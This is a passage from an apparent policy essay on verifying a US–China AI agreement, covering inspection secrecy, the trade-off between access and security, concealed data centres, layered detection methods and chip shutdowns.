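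The deadline for repairs should depend on the flaw. A firmware update may take weeks, but a mistake in a chip's circuits may be impossible to correct without replacing the chip. A separate, shorter deadline should cover temporary protection, such as disconnecting the controller from outside networks. Ninety days would be a reasonable starting point for firmware repairs, with extensions only if both sides agreed. The office should delay publication until owners have had time to install the fix, because an announcement would also help attackers.

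The OPCW's penalties work better against individuals than against states. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the treaty's ban on disclosure has no end date. The organisation can discipline current staff, withhold some financial benefits from former staff and, in serious cases, waive immunity so that a court can try them. If a state appears responsible, the organisation's head may ask its Executive Council to act. A commission can also consider disputes between a state and the organisation. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so an AI agreement would need a separate compensation fund to reassure private data-centre owners.

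Punishing the two main members would be harder under the MIRI draft, because either could use its veto over inspections to block a finding against itself as well. An independent panel could at least establish and publish the facts.

### What if the flaw weakens verification?

Some flaws would let a host falsify the evidence that inspectors rely on. Both sides should learn of such a flaw immediately, even if the host has not yet repaired it, because the inspecting party needs to know which earlier readings it can still trust. They should then recheck a sample of the evidence collected since the last reliable test.

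There should be one narrow exception, for cases where inspectors suspect that the host is already using the flaw to cheat. Warning the host would give it time to delete the traces, so inspectors could first tell the joint office and secure the evidence. They would still have to tell the host within a few days.

The MIRI draft requires chips to be switched off when checks are inadequate, which also gives hosts a reason to conceal these flaws. If thousands of sites used the same faulty sensor, one report could shut down all of them. A host would be more likely to report a flaw if the agreement let its chips keep running during repairs, with inspectors on site to gather the evidence the sensor had failed to provide. A host that had known about the flaw and hidden it would lose that right.

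### Could anyone detect a breach?

Access logs and numbered copies help investigators trace a leaked document, but an inspector can describe a flaw from memory without leaving a record. The OPCW partly avoids this problem by treating careless handling as a violation even if nothing leaks. Investigators only have to show that someone broke the procedures and created a clear risk of disclosure. An inspector who failed to report a flaw on time could face a penalty on the same basis, if someone could show that the inspector had noticed it.

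Proving that a government misused what it learned is much harder. If an attacker exploited the controller a year after the visit, the host could not tell whether the inspector had passed on the flaw or somebody else had found it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND researchers Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Their data predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws, so the present figure is probably higher. A guilty government could believably claim that somebody else had found the flaw, and a host could accuse an innocent government.

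Reciprocal visits might provide a weak clue. If American sites had quietly replaced or isolated the controller before the manufacturer announced a fix, Chinese inspectors could ask why. A government that wanted to use the flaw for an attack could avoid giving this clue by leaving some of its own machines unprotected.

Nobody can make an inspector forget a flaw, so the surest protection is to repair it before a rival can use it. For flaws that the host cannot fix quickly, an agreement should rely more on withholding the facts from inspectors who do not need them than on promises about what happens to their notes.

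## How much can be withheld before verification fails?

Withholding information from inspectors protects a host's secrets but also makes cheating easier to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that sometimes no level of access is both enough to prove compliance and safe for the host. Two states may then fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off.

### Coe and Vaynman's theory

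In the model, one state could secretly build a weapon and another wants to prevent it. Without a deal, the first state builds the weapon, and the other may respond with an arms race or a war. Both could avoid these outcomes if the first state promised not to build it in return for concessions.

The other state will accept this promise only if it would probably notice a violation. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Satellites and spies can sometimes meet it without inspections. If they can't, the host must let inspectors in, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the deal.

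If inspections carried no security risk, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting cheating was, because the host could show inspectors everything. Coe and Vaynman also prove that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

They test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in the open, so spies and journalists could check the naval limits. Air forces were harder to check because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its naval chiefs feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

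During the Cold War, American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised they could not accept such visits at their own. The INF Treaty became possible after they proposed narrower inspections, such as the gate checks at Votkinsk.

Iraq's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits were to presidential palaces or to the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam Hussein as well as the weapons secrets. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

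These cases support the theory, but they do not rule out other explanations. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have had more than one reason to keep inspectors out. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had decided that their military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which suggests that the severity of the trade-off depends on who judges it. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

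Later writers have added conditions to the theory. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before the risk of espionage matters. An analysis on the security website War on the Rocks finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, so bad relations alone need not prevent a deal.

*Dual Use Deception*, which Vaynman wrote with Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to inspect. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they come across more unrelated secrets when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and business. Daley places AI data centres between two of the paper's examples: missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and fermenters in biotechnology plants, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

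### How much access is enough?

A simplified version of the theory shows how much a host can withhold. Let *a* be the level of access that inspectors have. That level works only if it meets both of these conditions:

p(a) × L ≥ G

S(a) < B

Here p(a) is the chance that inspectors with access a detect cheating, L is what the host loses if they do, and G is what it gains by cheating. S(a) is the harm that access a does to the host's security, and B is the host's benefit from the deal. The host can withhold any fact as long as the chance of detection stays at or above G/L.

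Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the host would gain 30 by cheating and lose 50 if caught, and that the deal is worth 40 to it. Inspectors then need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and the harm to the host's security must stay below 40. The first four rows of the table show ordinary levels of access, and the last adds a protective measure.

| Access | Chance of detection | p × L (must reach 30) | Security cost (must be below 40) | Result |
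|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate checks only | 20% | 10 | 5 | Too little detection |
| Counting chips in sampled racks | 40% | 20 | 25 | Too little detection |
| Counting chips and reading workload records | 70% | 35 | 60 | Too dangerous for the host |
| Free access to the whole site | 90% | 45 | 90 | Too dangerous for the host |
| Counting chips, with records checked on a trusted cluster | 65% | 32.5 | 30 | Works |

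No ordinary level of access makes a deal possible. The trusted cluster would allow one because inspectors learn only whether the records pass, which halves the harm to security. It also makes detection slightly less likely, and a deal would no longer be possible if the chance of detection fell below 60 per cent.

A heavier penalty could have a similar effect. If the host would lose 75 instead of 50, counting chips would be enough, because 40 per cent of 75 is 30. But states cannot raise the penalty at will, because in Coe and Vaynman's model the other state punishes cheating largely by withdrawing its concessions, and it will not concede more than the deal is worth to it.

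No government could fill in such a table with reliable figures, so the required chance of detection would be a political choice, as the number of inspections was in the test-ban talks. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

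### Military and mixed-use sites

At a military or intelligence data centre, even the number of chips may be secret, so a basic inspection already carries a high security risk. Barnett (2026), who also worked on the MIRI draft, warns in *The Closing Window* that states may refuse to include such sites in an agreement, and points out that an honest state would still have to convince its rivals that it had no large undeclared stock of chips there. Satellite images, studies of the power supply and supply-chain records could partly replace visits.

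The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for excluding military sites from close monitoring. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that a deal that opened the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

The omission was tolerable because a bomb also needs nuclear material, and the plants that make it are large, slow and hard to disguise. An AI agreement has no similar safeguard for a military data centre that already has its chips. The state could train a forbidden model there without using any inspected site, so exempting the data centre would be safe only if it had too few chips to matter.

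The number of chips needed to exceed an agreement's training limit depends on where that limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten list draft agreements that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (the MIRI draft), 10^25 or 10^27. The next table shows how long H100 chips would take to reach each limit at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Chips outside inspection | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
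|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | More than 300 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

With a limit of 10^27, a state could keep inspectors out of an intelligence site with 1,000 chips at little risk to the agreement, but with the MIRI limit, the same site could complete a banned run in less than two weeks. States would have to count all exempt sites together, because several could split one run between them.

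Better algorithms would make a high limit less safe over time, so a state could safely keep fewer chips from inspectors. Barnett cites estimates of up to a 60-fold gain in efficiency each year, while Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain.

Mixed sites, where AI chips share a hall with computers that handle payrolls or radar data, are often easier to deal with because the host can move the AI chips to a separate hall. This reduces the security risk without making cheating harder to detect. Under the START I treaty, the two sides similarly agreed not to keep long-range missiles at space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues do not insist on separation, because mixed sites are common and moving the chips could be more trouble than monitoring them where they are.

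Separation cannot help if the same chips run both AI and other secret work, such as weapons simulations. For such cases, the MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the numerical precision chips can use. Scientific simulations usually need very precise numbers, while AI training is fastest with rough ones. A chip restricted to precise arithmetic could therefore continue the simulations but would train AI models much more slowly. Inspectors would have to check the restriction but would not need to see the simulations.

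### When a host keeps refusing

Inspectors often cannot tell whether a host that refuses a request is protecting a secret or cheating. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation or as a violation in itself. Iraq shows the danger of presuming that the host is guilty.

Inspectors can estimate how much a refusal should count against a host. Suppose cheating hosts refuse three requests in five and honest hosts refuse one in five. Each refusal then triples the odds that the host is cheating. If inspectors start with odds of 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent, one refusal raises the probability to 13 per cent and three raise it to 57 per cent.

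This assumes that the refusals are unrelated. If a single secret machine explains all three, they are hardly more suspicious than one refusal. Refusals in several unconnected parts of the site are better evidence of cheating.

Even innocent refusals lower the chance of detecting cheating, but an agreement can address this without anyone having to decide whether the host is guilty. It could cap the number of unanswered requests at each site and require the host to switch off the affected chips once it exceeds the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would decide on such a shutdown, so neither the United States nor China would have to accuse the other of cheating. However, the two governments appoint and can dismiss the body's head, so they could still put pressure on it.

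### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors will not learn from a host's declared sites whether it has undeclared ones, however much it reveals there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to fail as developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why small sites are hard to see. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling plants that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. They cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

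Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip threshold is based on one analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

At the MIRI limit, a container of 100 chips could complete a banned run in four months, so satellites would be of little use and inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. If the agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to find these older chips once.

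Informants can expose a hidden site without inspectors needing access to the host's other sites. The MIRI draft would require states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A small site needs few staff, so whistleblowing also becomes less effective as sites shrink.

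### Should states open their sites or wait for better tools?

Scher and Thiergart would make up for immature technology with more physical access. This would make detection more likely in the near term, but it would also increase the security risk. They assume governments are strongly committed to an agreement, but a government that feared for its security might not be.

Baker and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality and on having several independent kinds of evidence. They propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, but weaker versions could also be useful together. If two independent layers each have a 40 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 64 per cent, rising to 78 per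 cent with three such layers.

Two such layers would meet the 60 per cent requirement in the earlier example, provided their combined security cost stayed below 40. The benefit is smaller if one deception can defeat several layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, for instance, both fail if everyone involved stays loyal to the host.

*Verification for International AI Governance* relies on purpose-built hardware and a jointly checked data centre, which would reduce the security risks. Its conclusions are fairly optimistic despite pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Its conclusions are much less optimistic for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where severe political obstacles are likely.

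Daley is less confident that technology can solve the problem. A host that fears what better software could infer from its records will release less, which leaves inspectors less certain and gives them a reason to demand more. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the host can check what each monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, but admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

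Barnett sees delay as the main danger. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove it has deleted every copy, so inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large ones. Barnett considers a state's refusal of inspections reversible, but expects the spread of untracked chips to be difficult to undo and progress in algorithms to be almost impossible to undo.

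Waiting for better instruments could therefore make each visit safer for the host but leave inspectors with far more to find. It makes more sense to start counting chips early, since this exposes relatively little, and meanwhile develop the tools for checking workloads.

### Switching the chips off

If no level of access satisfies both sides, the host can keep its secrets by shutting off its chips, which Barnett describes as a last resort. Inspectors from rival states would confirm that the chips were off, which they can do without learning anything about past workloads.

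A shutdown would be expensive. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, a site with 100,000 H100s has about $3.1 billion worth of chips. If chips stay useful for four years, each year of shutdown wastes nearly $800 million, not counting lost services. The shutdown also reduces the host's benefit from the deal. If the remaining harm to its security outweighs that benefit, the host would be better off with no agreement. Barnett expects restrictions on AI to require greater sacrifices as economies, armed forces and individuals come to depend on it.

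Besides the number and location of the chips, a shutdown can reveal what they had been doing, because a rival could watch which civilian or military services slowed down or stopped when the site lost power. The host could hide this by gradually moving the work elsewhere first, but only if it had enough spare chips at sites where it accepted inspections.

The host could also expel the inspectors and switch everything back on. The other side would know at once but might have little time to respond, because 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in just over a day. Removing essential cables and storing them elsewhere under seal would delay a restart. Destroying the chips and closing the chip factories would delay it far longer, and Scher and colleagues think rebuilding could take a decade or more. They chose not to require this because it would also end the safe uses of existing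 AI.
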